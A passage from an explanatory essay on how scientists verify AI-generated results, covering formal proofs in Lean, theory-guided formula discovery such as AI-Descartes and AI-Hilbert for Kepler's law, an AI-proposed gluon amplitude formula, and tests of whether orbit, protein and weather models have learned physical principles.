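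Appel and Haken had written their programs for this one problem, so a bug could easily have gone unnoticed. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a version of the whole proof in Coq, a proof assistant, which is software that accepts a formally written proof only if every step follows fixed logical rules. A fairly small program called the kernel does the checking, and mathematicians use the same kernel for every proof. They still rely on a machine, as Tymoczko said, but this one has a long record on other problems, and a sceptic can write another kernel to compare with it.

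AI systems now write proofs of this kind. Multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers) in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications, and cleverer methods take fewer. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach, and many researchers expected it to be 2. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof that it is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that half of the result, a method that reaches 9/4, had appeared in October. Several mathematicians soon proved that half in their own ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) presents it for other specialists. The other half is that no method can do better. Nobody could establish this by running programs, because it covers every possible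 program, including those nobody has written.

OpenAI also wrote the result in Lean, another proof assistant. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an independent rebuild that ran to 257,771 lines. Two separately written kernels accepted it, and it used only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof's steps are therefore valid, but people still have to read the theorem and decide whether it means what they think it means, which is much less work than checking the steps. Maier read the file that states the theorem and calls it short and readable. The file defines which operations a program may use, counts each as one unit, and defines ω as the lowest achievable growth rate.

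Even so, the formal theorem differs from the 111-page paper. The paper allows programs to divide and the Lean version does not, though Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division does not change the exponent over infinite number systems. The paper also gives a minimum for each size of matrix, n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, which the Lean proof does not cover, so a reader who cites that minimum is relying on the written proof alone. In October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, none of them formalised, because of a sign error.

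A formal theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. OpenAI's proof implies that any circuit able to tell whether all the entries in a list are different must exceed a certain size. If no such circuit existed, the statement would still be true but worthless. Go Check Yourself ruled this out by constructing a working circuit in Lean for every word length.

### Kepler's law from Newton's premises

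In natural science the premises are claims about the world, and they can be false. Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year, is a good example because the whole derivation fits in a paragraph. Take two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, a distance d apart, which circle their common centre of mass at distances d₁ and d₂. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes*, list these premises:

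- centre of mass: m₁d₁ = m₂d₂
- distance: d = d₁ + d₂
- gravitational force: F_g = Gm₁m₂/d²
- centrifugal force: F_c = m₂d₂w²
- balance of forces: F_g = F_c
- period: p = 2π/w

Here G is the gravitational constant, w is the angular speed and p is the time for one orbit. The masses, distances and period are all positive. The first two premises give d₂ = m₁d/(m₁ + m₂). Setting the two forces equal and cancelling m₂ gives Gm₁/d² = d₂w². Substituting for d₂ gives w² = G(m₁ + m₂)/d³, and therefore

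p = √(4π²d³ / G(m₁ + m₂))

This formula is an application of Newton's principles. Anyone who accepts the premises for a pair of bodies must accept the formula for that pair, even if no one has observed it.

### Fitting a formula, then trying to prove it

AI systems usually reach such formulas by starting from data instead. Symbolic regression searches for a formula, built from operations such as multiplication and square roots, that fits a set of measurements. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that many formulas may fit a small or noisy data set equally well, though only a few agree with accepted theory.

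Cornelio and colleagues built AI-Descartes to find those few. A user supplies the data, the premises and the permitted operations. The system first searches for several simple formulas that fit. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, then tries to derive each one from the premises. If it fails, the system measures how far the formula is from one that does follow. It therefore reports two errors for a formula f, which can take this form:

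ε(f) = max |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ| / |yᵢ|

β(f) = max |f(xᵢ) − f_B(xᵢ)| / |f_B(xᵢ)|

The data error, ε(f), is the largest relative gap between the formula's value f(xᵢ) and the measurement yᵢ, where xᵢ stands for the inputs of the i-th observation. The reasoning error, β(f), replaces yᵢ with f_B(xᵢ), the value that follows from the background theory B. Nobody has to write out f_B, because B already determines its value. The system can also calculate the reasoning error over the whole range between the data points, where there are no measurements.

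The team tried this on the solar system, on planets of other stars and on pairs of stars that orbit each other. These are some of the candidates for p, in scaled units:

| Data | Candidate formula | Data error | Reasoning error at the data points | Reasoning error over the range |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Solar system | √(0.1319d³) | 0.64% | 0.52% | 0.52% |
| Other planets | √(0.1319d³/m₁) | 8.2% | 0.52% | 0.52% |
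| Other planets | √(m₁²m₂³/d + 0.1319d³/m₁) | 16% | 11% | over 55,000% |
| Double stars | (√d³ + m₁³m₂/√d)/√(m₁ + m₂) | 0.31% | 0.31% | prover ran out of time |
| Double stars | √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)) | 0.53% | 0.08% | 0.20% |

The third formula fits the data points only moderately well and gives absurd values between them, which the measurements alone could not have revealed. For the double stars, the formula with the larger data error is better because it is almost exactly Kepler's law. The solar-system formula leaves out the masses, which works there because the planets are so light. When the team extended the range of each variable tenfold, the formula failed for heavier bodies.

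None of these formulas follows exactly from the premises. The last one has 0.9967 where the law has 1, because the search fits its constants to imperfect measurements. An earlier version of the work, *AI Descartes* (2021), reports the same problem with textbook physics formulas. Of five that the search found, the prover could derive only one directly, and in another the fitted constant was 0.5022 instead of ½. The remedy is to replace the fitted number with an unknown constant and check whether some value makes the formula provable. This worked for the other four, but it verifies only the form of the formula.

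A derivable formula can also be the wrong one. Irving Langmuir's theory of how gas sticks to a surface assumes a fixed number of identical sites, each holding at most one molecule. Molecules land at a rate proportional to the pressure and the number of empty sites, and leave at a rate proportional to the number of full ones. If the two rates are equal, the amount of gas on the surface is

N = N_max·KP / (1 + KP)

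where P is the pressure, N_max is the number of sites and K measures how strongly the gas sticks. For isobutane on a mineral called silicalite, the prover verified a formula of this shape whose largest error was 51%. Two formulas with the shape expected for a surface with two kinds of site had largest errors of 10% and 14%, but the prover ran out of time on both. The proof of the first formula was valid, and the likely fault is the premise that all the sites are alike.

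### A certificate that others can check

AI-Descartes brings in theory only after it has found its candidates. Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving scientific discovery by unifying data and background knowledge with AI Hilbert*, use theory during the search, and their system returns a proof along with the formula. Every premise has to be a polynomial, an expression built from variables by addition, subtraction and multiplication. The system rearranges each equation into the form hⱼ = 0 and each inequality into the form gᵢ ≥ 0. It then looks for a law q = 0 and a certificate:

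q = α₀ + Σ αᵢgᵢ + Σ βⱼhⱼ

The multipliers α₀ and αᵢ are sums of squares, so they are never negative. The multipliers βⱼ can be any polynomials and are unrelated to the reasoning error β(f). Wherever the premises hold, each hⱼ is zero and each αᵢgᵢ is at least zero, so q cannot be negative. If the premises are all equations, the α terms drop out and q must be zero.

Deriving Kepler's law needs only equations. To keep π out of the algebra, the team defined p as the period divided by 2π, so wp = 1. In the following certificate, d = d₁ + d₂ and A = m₁d₁d₂² + m₂d₁²d₂ + 2m₂d₁d₂².

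| Premise | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| m₁d₁ − m₂d₂ = 0 | −d₂²p²w² |
| d²F_g − Gm₁m₂ = 0 | −p² |
| F_c − m₂d₂w² = 0 | d²p² |
| F_c − F_g = 0 | −d²p² |
| wp − 1 = 0 | A(wp + 1) |

Multiplying each premise by its partner and adding the results cancels the forces and the angular speed, leaving Gm₁m₂p² − A = 0. A equals m₁m₂d³/(m₁ + m₂) by the centre-of-mass premise, so Gp² = d³/(m₁ + m₂). Restoring the 2π gives Kepler's law.

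The published paper omits the minus sign from the fourth multiplier, and without it the forces do not cancel. The error does not affect the law, and anyone who multiplies out the terms will find it in a few minutes. Finding a certificate is much harder than checking one. For the power that two orbiting masses lose in gravitational waves, the search problem had 416,392 candidate terms, and the system needed 640 gigabytes of memory and about four hours just to write it out. The resulting proof has three multipliers.

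When the premises do not imply any suitable law, the system minimises a combined score:

Σ |q(xᵢ)| + λ·dᶜ

The first part measures how badly the law fits the data. The second part, dᶜ, is the distance between q and the nearest expression that has a certificate, and the user chooses λ to set how much theory counts relative to data. Removing premises then shows how many measurements they replace. With all the premises, the system needed no data to recover Kepler's law. It needed 46 simulated observations without the centre-of-mass premise and 71 without any premises. Those observations were free of noise, so the system would presumably need more real ones.

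These savings are available only where someone can write the theory in the required form. AI-Hilbert cannot directly handle premises that contain derivatives or integrals, which much of physics uses, and the team could not run it with more than 15 variables when the certificates were complicated. AI-Descartes uses a more flexible logic, but no program can decide every question in that logic. Cornelio and colleagues found that the prover sometimes solved large problems and got stuck on small ones.

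### A formula for gluons

Some recent results in theoretical physics came from an AI system's guess, which other derivations then confirmed. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists calculate the probability that they interact from a quantity called the scattering amplitude. Many believed that, at the simplest level of approximation, this amplitude was zero when one gluon spins in the opposite sense to all the others. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) shows that the usual argument for this fails for a special alignment of the gluons' momenta.

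The paper gives explicit formulas for up to six gluons, and the six-gluon formula has 32 terms. In one region, each formula reduces to a simple product, which suggested a formula for any number of gluons. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT‑5.2 proposed this general formula and an internal OpenAI model later proved it. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that the proof took 12 hours to produce and that the physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

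A pattern that holds for six gluons may fail for seven, so the pattern alone was weak evidence for the guessed formula. The physicists checked the formula with the Berends–Giele recursion, an established method that builds the amplitude for more gluons from amplitudes for fewer. If the formula satisfies the recursion, it holds for every number of gluons. They also checked it against a known limit, the soft theorem. As one gluon's energy falls towards zero, the amplitude must approach a known factor times the amplitude without that gluon. A wrong formula might pass this second test, but the test is useful for catching slips in a long calculation.

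The special alignment exists only if the momenta are complex numbers or if spacetime has two dimensions of time, so no collider can produce it and no experiment could have tested the result. A derivation is enough to verify the conclusion, which is about what the accepted theory of gluons implies. One of OpenAI's vice-presidents is a co-author, but any specialist can check the result independently by repeating the recursion. A second paper, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), applies the same method to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, which nobody has detected.

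The earlier belief that the amplitude was zero also rested on a derivation. Its steps were sound for ordinary momenta, but physicists had applied the conclusion to cases its premises did not cover.

### Writing the premises in Lean

To prevent mistakes of this kind, *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) proposes that research agents write their assumptions, data and conclusions in Lean. The agent suggests a mathematical model and lists every assumption that the user did not supply. Lean checks the reasoning, and a scientist then approves or rejects the assumptions and the final statement. If the scientist rejects anything, the agent tries again.

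Two agents, based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each solved four small problems correctly, including when to add salt to water so that it boils soonest and how a cup of coffee cools. Across the eight runs, people had to read 292 of the 2,277 lines of proof, or about 13%, in between one and six rounds of review. That is much less to read, but a reviewer can easily spot a strange assumption in problems this familiar. In an unfamiliar field, the lines people have to read may be the hardest ones to judge.

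One of the problems shows how an answer can depend on the assumptions chosen. Someone draws ten balls from a box of 50, and all ten are black. Across similar boxes, the proportion of black balls averages 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The task is to find the probability that the next ball is black. This depends on how the proportions are distributed across boxes, which the problem doesn't specify. One could assume that whoever filled the boxes had a tendency to pick black balls that varied between boxes according to a beta distribution, a common choice for proportions. The answer is then 84.0% if the 0.1 describes the spread of that tendency and 81.5% if it describes the spread of the boxes' actual contents, and Lean would accept a correct proof of either.

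Medvedev and colleagues also leave people to decide whether the formal conclusion answers the original question. In *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn that translating an informal problem into a formal statement can introduce errors unless a user checks it. They add that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms to translate into, and that quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other.

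### Conflicting and approximate premises

An inconsistency of that sort is more serious than it may seem, because anything at all follows from contradictory premises. In AI-Hilbert, such premises yield a certificate that −1 is at least zero, and from there a certificate for any law whatever. Cory-Wright and colleagues therefore limit how many premises the system may use and let the data help to choose among them. In one test they supplied two incompatible premises about light. One was Einstein's, that its speed c is constant. The other was Newtonian, that light sent out sideways from an object moving at speed v travels at √(v² + c²). Using measurements from atomic clocks, the system dropped the Newtonian premise and derived Einstein's formula for the rate of a moving clock:

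f/f₀ = √(1 − v²/c²)

where f₀ is the clock's rate at rest. The data were essential here. When Cornelio and colleagues replaced Einstein's premise with the Newtonian one, their theorem prover confirmed that the resulting theory was free of contradictions. It implies that moving clocks do not slow down at all, which is false, but logic alone gives no reason to reject it.

Most derivations about real things also contain premises known to be slightly false. For example, Kepler's law ignores the pull of the other planets. Such premises do no harm if someone can prove a limit on the resulting error, as AI-Descartes did by showing that its formula for double stars stays within 0.2% of the theory over the whole range. Often nobody can prove such a limit. The density functional calculations used to screen crystals come from quantum mechanics, but scientists know their typical error from comparisons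 with measurements. Anyone who uses such a calculation is relying partly on a derivation and partly on a track record, and has to check again whether the new crystal resembles those already measured.

### What derivation can do for a new principle

With these qualifications, scientists can check an application by deriving it from accepted theory, but they cannot check a principle that goes beyond the theory this way. If the principle contradicts the theory, at least one of them is wrong, but the contradiction does not show which. If the principle is consistent with the theory, the theory could still be true and the principle false, so the theory alone cannot prove the principle. Medvedev and colleagues point out that a theory does not follow from observations either, however many there are, because it generalises from them. Scientists can prove the principle only if they add a premise, such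 as a model of how probable each observation would be under each theory.

A conclusion that looks like a new principle may turn out to follow from accepted theory. Kepler's third law, published in 1619, was a pattern in observations that nobody could derive until Newton derived it from gravity in 1687. Newton's derivation also corrected the law. Kepler's version uses the same constant for every planet, while Newton's includes the sum of the Sun's and the planet's masses. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, which makes its year about 0.05% shorter than it would be if its mass were negligible. So if an AI system proposes what looks like a new law, it is worth trying to derive it. Failure to find a derivation is only weak evidence that none exists, since provers often run out of time. AI-Descartes can sometimes show that a formula does not follow from the premises by finding a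 counterexample, a set of values that satisfies the premises but not the formula.

If a principle does not follow from accepted theory, there are still easy ways to look for errors in it. The simplest is to check the units. In Kepler's law, d³/(G(m₁ + m₂)) has units of seconds squared, as the square of a period should. A law with d² in place of d³ would fail this check, but one with m₁ in place of m₁ + m₂ would pass.

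Scientists can also check whether a formula makes sense in extreme cases. For methane on mica, AI-Descartes found a formula that fitted Langmuir's measurements to within 5%, while the formula it could prove fitted only to within 13%. But the better-fitting formula gives a negative amount of gas at very low pressure, which is impossible.

A new principle should also agree with the old theory wherever the old theory has been tested. At 100 metres per second, Einstein's formula predicts that a clock slows by about six parts in a hundred trillion, which is too little to notice in everyday life. The false Newtonian premise also passes this test, since it implies no slowing at any speed. Checks like these can therefore eliminate a bad principle but cannot distinguish between two that pass.

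For that choice scientists need an observation, and a derivation can show them which one to make. Take three quantities, A, B and C, each of which is either +1 or −1. At least two of them must be equal, so

P(A = B) + P(A = C) + P(B = C) ≥ 1

where P stands for probability. Cory-Wright and colleagues derived this, a version of an inequality named after the physicist John Bell, from the axioms of probability. Experiments on particles violate it. Since the derivation is valid, the fault must lie in a premise, and physicists blame local realism, roughly the idea that particles have definite properties before anyone measures them and that distant measurements cannot affect them. People had argued about that idea for decades without an experiment to decide it, until Bell's 1964 derivation gave them something to measure.

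## Tests of whether accurate models have learned general principles

Scientists may want to rely on a trained model's prediction even when nobody can derive the conclusion. The number of experiments they need to check the model depends on what it has learned. A model that has learned the equivalent of a principle, such as the law of gravity, should also be right about cases unlike its training data. But if it has learned only regularities that hold among familiar cases, each new kind of case needs its own experiments. Suppose biologists want to use a structure predictor on 50 unfamiliar protein families, and 20 measured structures are enough to check one family. At $100,000 a structure, checking every family would cost $100 million. Checking five families and relying on a learned principle for the rest would cost $10 million.

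Since accuracy on ordinary test cases cannot show which kind of model it is, researchers alter a case in a way whose effect an accepted principle already settles, and see whether the model's output changes to match. By Kepler's third law, for example, a planet moved to four times its distance from the Sun must take eight times as long to complete an orbit. If the principle gives the value F(x) for a case x and the model gives f(x), the test compares

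f(x′) − f(x) with F(x′) − F(x)

where x′ is the altered case. No laboratory has to measure anything, since the principle supplies the right answer.

### Planetary orbits and Newton's force

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, would infer the gravitational force from Kepler's elliptical orbits. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and trained the network to predict each planet's next position from earlier ones. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

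The team then trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with thousands of systems, they used symbolic regression to find a formula that summarised the predicted forces. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between the two masses. One of the five, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not depend on distance.

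As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a much simpler method, which estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on these estimates recovered Newton's law from all five samples. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the transformer had to infer the masses, and a light planet's mass barely affects its orbit. To partly make up for this, they included two known forces from each test system in the transformer's extra training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the transformer's formula was still wrong.

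An experiment with the board game Othello suggests how a model can predict so well without learning the principle. The team trained networks to predict moves from sequences of earlier moves, then had one reconstruct the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one, so the network could predict moves without representing the whole board correctly.

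*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit failure to the network's design. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so it had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not work out distances or forces. Liu's team used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many earlier positions the network could use.

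Two positions are enough for a Newtonian prediction. Over a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a·Δt²

where r(t) is the planet's position at time t and a is the acceleration that gravity causes there. To see what each network had learned, the team used probes, which are simple formulas that try to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

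| Positions available | Match with the force | Match with the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A transformer can therefore learn something very close to Newton's force, contrary to what the earlier failure suggested. But the network with 100 positions, which fits ellipses, predicted orbits more accurately, so a scientist choosing by accuracy would have picked it. Liu and colleagues tried two positions because they knew the form of Newton's law, and they could not have looked for the force without knowing what it was. Finding a quantity with a probe also doesn't show that the network uses it.

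Every star in these simulations had the same mass, and the network with the force cannot calculate a planet's acceleration from two positions. It therefore could not detect a heavier star and would predict the wrong orbit. It may have learned the force around stars of that mass without learning how force depends on mass.

### Proteins with an altered binding site

For proteins, researchers know the relevant physics but often cannot calculate its consequences exactly. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested four programs that predict how a protein and a small molecule, called a ligand, fit together: AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. The main example was CDK2, a protein with a pocket that holds the molecule ATP. Positive charges in the pocket help hold ATP, which is negatively charged.

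In three separate tests, the team replaced all 11 amino acids that touch ATP. The first test used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts. The second used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings fill the pocket. The third replaced each amino acid with one very different in size and polarity. The programs still mostly placed ATP in or near the pocket, sometimes with atoms overlapping. The team then made the same kinds of change to 285 other complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Of the ligands it had placed correctly before the changes, more than half stayed within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of the original position.

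To find out which of these predictions were wrong, Masters and colleagues simulated how the atoms would move and estimated how much of the time ATP would stay bound.

| CDK2 pocket | Time bound in the simulation |
|---|---:|
| Unaltered | 61% |
| All glycine | 42% |
| All phenylalanine | 0% |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% |

Leaving ATP in the glycine pocket was therefore reasonable, because ATP can still interact with the protein's backbone there and nothing blocks it. The failures are in the other two pockets, where the simulation rules out binding.

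The simulations also cast doubt on one apparent success. The team added methyl groups to glucose one at a time to weaken its binding to an enzyme. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of its pocket after the first addition, which the team describes as the expected response. But in the simulation, glucose with one methyl group stayed bound 81% of the time. That share fell to 6% only with the second, so Chai-1 responded in the right direction but one methyl group too early.

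The programs respond so little partly because much of their input stays the same. Most of them use related natural proteins and known structures from databases along with the protein's sequence, and changing 11 amino acids barely affects which relatives a search finds. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) adds that AlphaFold 3's training mainly rewards reproducing one structure per sequence, not predicting how a mutation changes the structure.

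Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, extended the test to whole proteins. They took 200 proteins and replaced between 5% and 70% of the amino acids, choosing substitutions likely to destroy the fold. Even with 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. That is not always a mistake, because natural proteins with quite different sequences can share a fold. Their test on 15 fold-switching proteins is more informative, because earlier experiments had shown which mutations make these proteins change shape. AlphaFold 3's predictions hardly changed in response to those mutations. The predictions of another program, ESMFold, which does not use related sequences, changed more, but it is unknown whether its new structures are correct.

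AlphaFold 3 can nevertheless do well with new ligands. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions with 557 unpublished crystal structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms of their observed positions, while a conventional docking program placed 41% that accurately. AlphaFold 3's accuracy did not depend noticeably on how closely a ligand resembled those in its training data.

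This could mean that the programs have learned some general chemistry, but all 557 ligands bind at the same site on one protein, and up to 326 of the laboratory's other Mac1 ligands were public before the programs' training ended. In 20 cases the ligand had opened a large loop in the protein, and AlphaFold 3 did not predict the opening in any of them. *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* reports a similar pattern in kinases, another group of proteins, where programs placed the ligand correctly but often got the shape of the pocket wrong. A chemist can rely on a record like Kim's when trying new ligands in a familiar pocket, but needs new measurements after redesigning the pocket.

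### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather models allow a different test, in which researchers withhold a kind of event during training and then compare the forecasts with what happened. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) did this with FourCastNet, which predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step to make longer forecasts. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so the team removed from the 1979–2015 records every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This roughly meant removing all storms of Categories 3 to 5. As a control, they removed the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. Two further training sets each left out strong storms in only one ocean basin. The team trained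 five models on each of these four sets and five on the full data, for a total of 25.

The team tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023, whose pressures fell below 970 hectopascals. The models trained on the full or randomly reduced data forecast the storms' strengthening fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. The models trained without strong storms barely forecast pressures below 980 hectopascals. If a forecast began when a storm was already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted it would weaken. Yet all three groups were about equally accurate on ordinary weather, so the usual scores would not have revealed this failure.

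Some learning carried over between oceans. Models trained without strong storms from the western Pacific still predicted that storms there would intensify, and for 3 of 13 storms they did about as well as models trained on the full data. But winter storms outside the tropics, which were in every training set, did not help the models predict strong tropical cyclones. Winter storms get their energy mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get it from heat released by condensing water.

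Sun and colleagues also checked a physical relation directly. Above the lowest layer of air, the wind around a cyclone should approximately satisfy

g·∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where r is the distance from the centre, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, V is the wind speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f represents the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts broke this relation, even those from models with the full data. Those models still forecast the storms fairly well, so a useful forecast does not show that a model has learned this principle.

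A later study, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), examines an unprecedented rainstorm over Dubai in April 2024. Rainfall averaged 60 millimetres across the area in 12 hours, compared with a previous maximum for the area of 33 in the training data. Five days ahead, two models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50. Sun and colleagues propose that the models had learned from heavier rain in similar storms elsewhere, which they call "translocation". To test this, they trained GraphCast further on altered records in which no similar storm outside the Dubai area produced more than 30 millimetres. Its forecast for Dubai then fell to just above 30, though it still predicted the wind and pressure patterns well.

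This result supports translocation but is weaker evidence against extrapolation, which means learning about strong events from weaker ones. The team left the strong storms out of the cyclone experiment, but here they kept the storms and gave them false rainfall totals. Even a model able to extrapolate would have learned from those records that such storms never bring more than 30 millimetres of rain.

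Weather models have done better in some other tests. In the cyclone paper, Sun and colleagues cite work by Hakim and Masanam, who introduced small local disturbances unlike any pattern in the training data and found that AI models could predict how the atmosphere would respond. This is evidence that the models have learned some dynamics and don't just match whole weather patterns. The result is still compatible with the cyclone failure, because the disturbances were not extreme. A model may have learned how air moves at familiar strengths but not at greater ones.

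Forecasts of strong storms have also improved since the FourCastNet experiment. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. Two of them improved on a leading conventional forecast by more near cyclones than over the whole globe, and reproduced a realistic relation between wind and pressure. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents WeatherNext Cyclones, which was also trained on a cyclone database and predicts intensity better than specialised regional models. Adding cyclone data is a sensible remedy if models cannot extrapolate to cyclones, but the improved forecasts do not show that the models have learned to extrapolate. Testing that would again require withholding strong storms from the training data.

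These tests need no laboratory work, but they can take a lot of computing. Training one FourCastNet model took about seven days on four graphics processors, so all 25 needed roughly 700 processor-days. The Dubai team considered retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch too expensive, so it briefly trained the existing models further on altered data.

### How to interpret a pass or a failure

A pass shows that the model's output follows the principle for the changes researchers tried, within the precision of the test. Other rules may also pass. If a force fell with distance as 1/r^2.01 instead of 1/r², the two predictions would differ by about 2% after a tenfold increase in distance. Researchers could rule out more alternatives by changing the masses as well as the distance, or by trying combinations of changes. Even then, a model that passes may be using many local rules that happen to agree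 with the principle in the tested range.

A model may make a wrong prediction for reasons other than a missing principle. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), which examines how video-generating models respond to forces, finds that they reproduce physical laws to varying degrees and notes that a wrong video need not mean a missing law. For example, a model might have learned how objects respond to a push but misjudge how hard the push is. Similarly, GraphCast predicted at most 60 millimetres of rain for five storms that brought about 90 or more, although its training data included a similar storm with 126. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the error to neural networks' tendency to smooth out small-scale detail, which lowers the peaks.

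Developers can also build a principle into a model. In a Hamiltonian neural network, for example, the equations that turn the network's output into motion conserve energy. This design guarantees energy conservation, but as Cornelio and colleagues point out, it verifies nothing beyond the structure that the developers built in.

When a principle is new, nobody yet knows how the model's output should change, so the test has no known correct answer to compare it with. Passing tests of known principles gives some reason to take the model's other predictions seriously, especially for similar changes, but verifying the new principle would still require an observation, as it did for Bell's inequality.

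### Understanding a galaxy

Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, object to treating the recovery of equations as the mark of scientific understanding. They write that papers in which AI "rediscovers" Newton's laws have had little effect on astronomy, because astronomers rarely look for fundamental equations. Most advances come from new observations that do not fit existing theory. In the case of galaxies, astronomers already know the main forces involved and can run realistic simulations, but to understand how galaxies evolve, they also need to know which processes matter at which scales and what sequence of events produced the galaxies they see. Ting and his co-authors add that understanding is partly social, since scientists have to be able to explain a system to one another.

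The objection is convincing as an account of what astronomers want, but a model can be reliable without giving anyone that kind of understanding. Someone who uses a model to predict an unobserved system still needs to know whether it will respond correctly to a larger mass or a stronger force. However, a test of one principle may leave much of a model unchecked. Many different galaxy histories are consistent with the same law of gravity, so a model could reproduce gravity perfectly and still be wrong about which smaller galaxies merged to form a particular large one. That history also depends on where the matter started and how the gas behaved.

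## Simulations and laboratory tests of predicted materials and proteins

A model's predictions can fit the right law and still be wrong about a particular crystal, so scientists also check predictions individually. A predicted material normally goes through a series of checks, each slower and more expensive than the last.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model score | The model estimates a low energy | Errors in the model or its training data |
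| Density functional theory (DFT) | The crystal has a lower energy than its known competitors, within the method's error | Heat, disorder and competitors nobody has listed |
| Synthesis | The recipe gives a solid product | The product may be something else |
| Identification | The measurements fit the proposed structure | Another structure may fit equally well |
| Property test | The sample conducts, magnetises or catalyses as hoped | Impurities may cause the effect, or the material may fail in a device |

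Few predictions reach the last row. AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches many candidates for the best solution, can rank materials by score, but Google DeepMind describes the highest-scoring ones as leads that someone still has to make and measure.

### How a calculation stands in for an experiment

Instead of tracking every electron in a crystal, DFT works with the electron density n, which is the number of electrons per unit of volume at each point. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that this density determines the lowest energy the electrons can have. Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham then wrote that energy as a sum of four terms:

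E[n] = T_s[n] + E_ext[n] + E_H[n] + E_xc[n]

The first term is the kinetic energy of imaginary electrons that have the right density but do not interact. The second is the attraction between the electrons and the atomic nuclei, and the third is the repulsion among the electrons when they are treated as a smooth cloud. E_xc covers everything else. A program starts with a guessed density, calculates the density that electrons would have in the resulting field, and uses that as its next guess. When the density stops changing, the program moves the atoms in the direction of the forces on them and repeats the process until the energy stops falling.

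Nobody has an exact, usable formula for E_xc, so every calculation uses an approximation, called a functional. The large materials databases mostly use PBE, which is fast. A newer functional, r²SCAN, is more accurate but slower. Errors in the functional partly cancel when researchers compare chemically similar compounds, so small energy differences between them can be meaningful even though the total energies are less accurate.

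A standard calculation also describes the crystal at absolute zero, with every atom in a fixed place. In a furnace, the arrangement that wins is the one with the lowest free energy, F = E − TS, where T is the temperature and S is the entropy, a measure of how many ways the atoms can be arranged. Suppose two metals share a set of sites equally. A random arrangement has an entropy of k ln 2 per site, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so at 1,000 °C disorder lowers the free energy by

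kT ln 2 ≈ 76 millielectronvolts per shared site

In MgTi₂NiO₆, magnesium and nickel make up two of every ten atoms, so disorder between them lowers the free energy by about 15 millielectronvolts per atom. An ordered arrangement must have an energy at least that much lower than the disordered one to be stable at that temperature. A calculation at absolute zero leaves out this effect.

### GNoME's stable crystals

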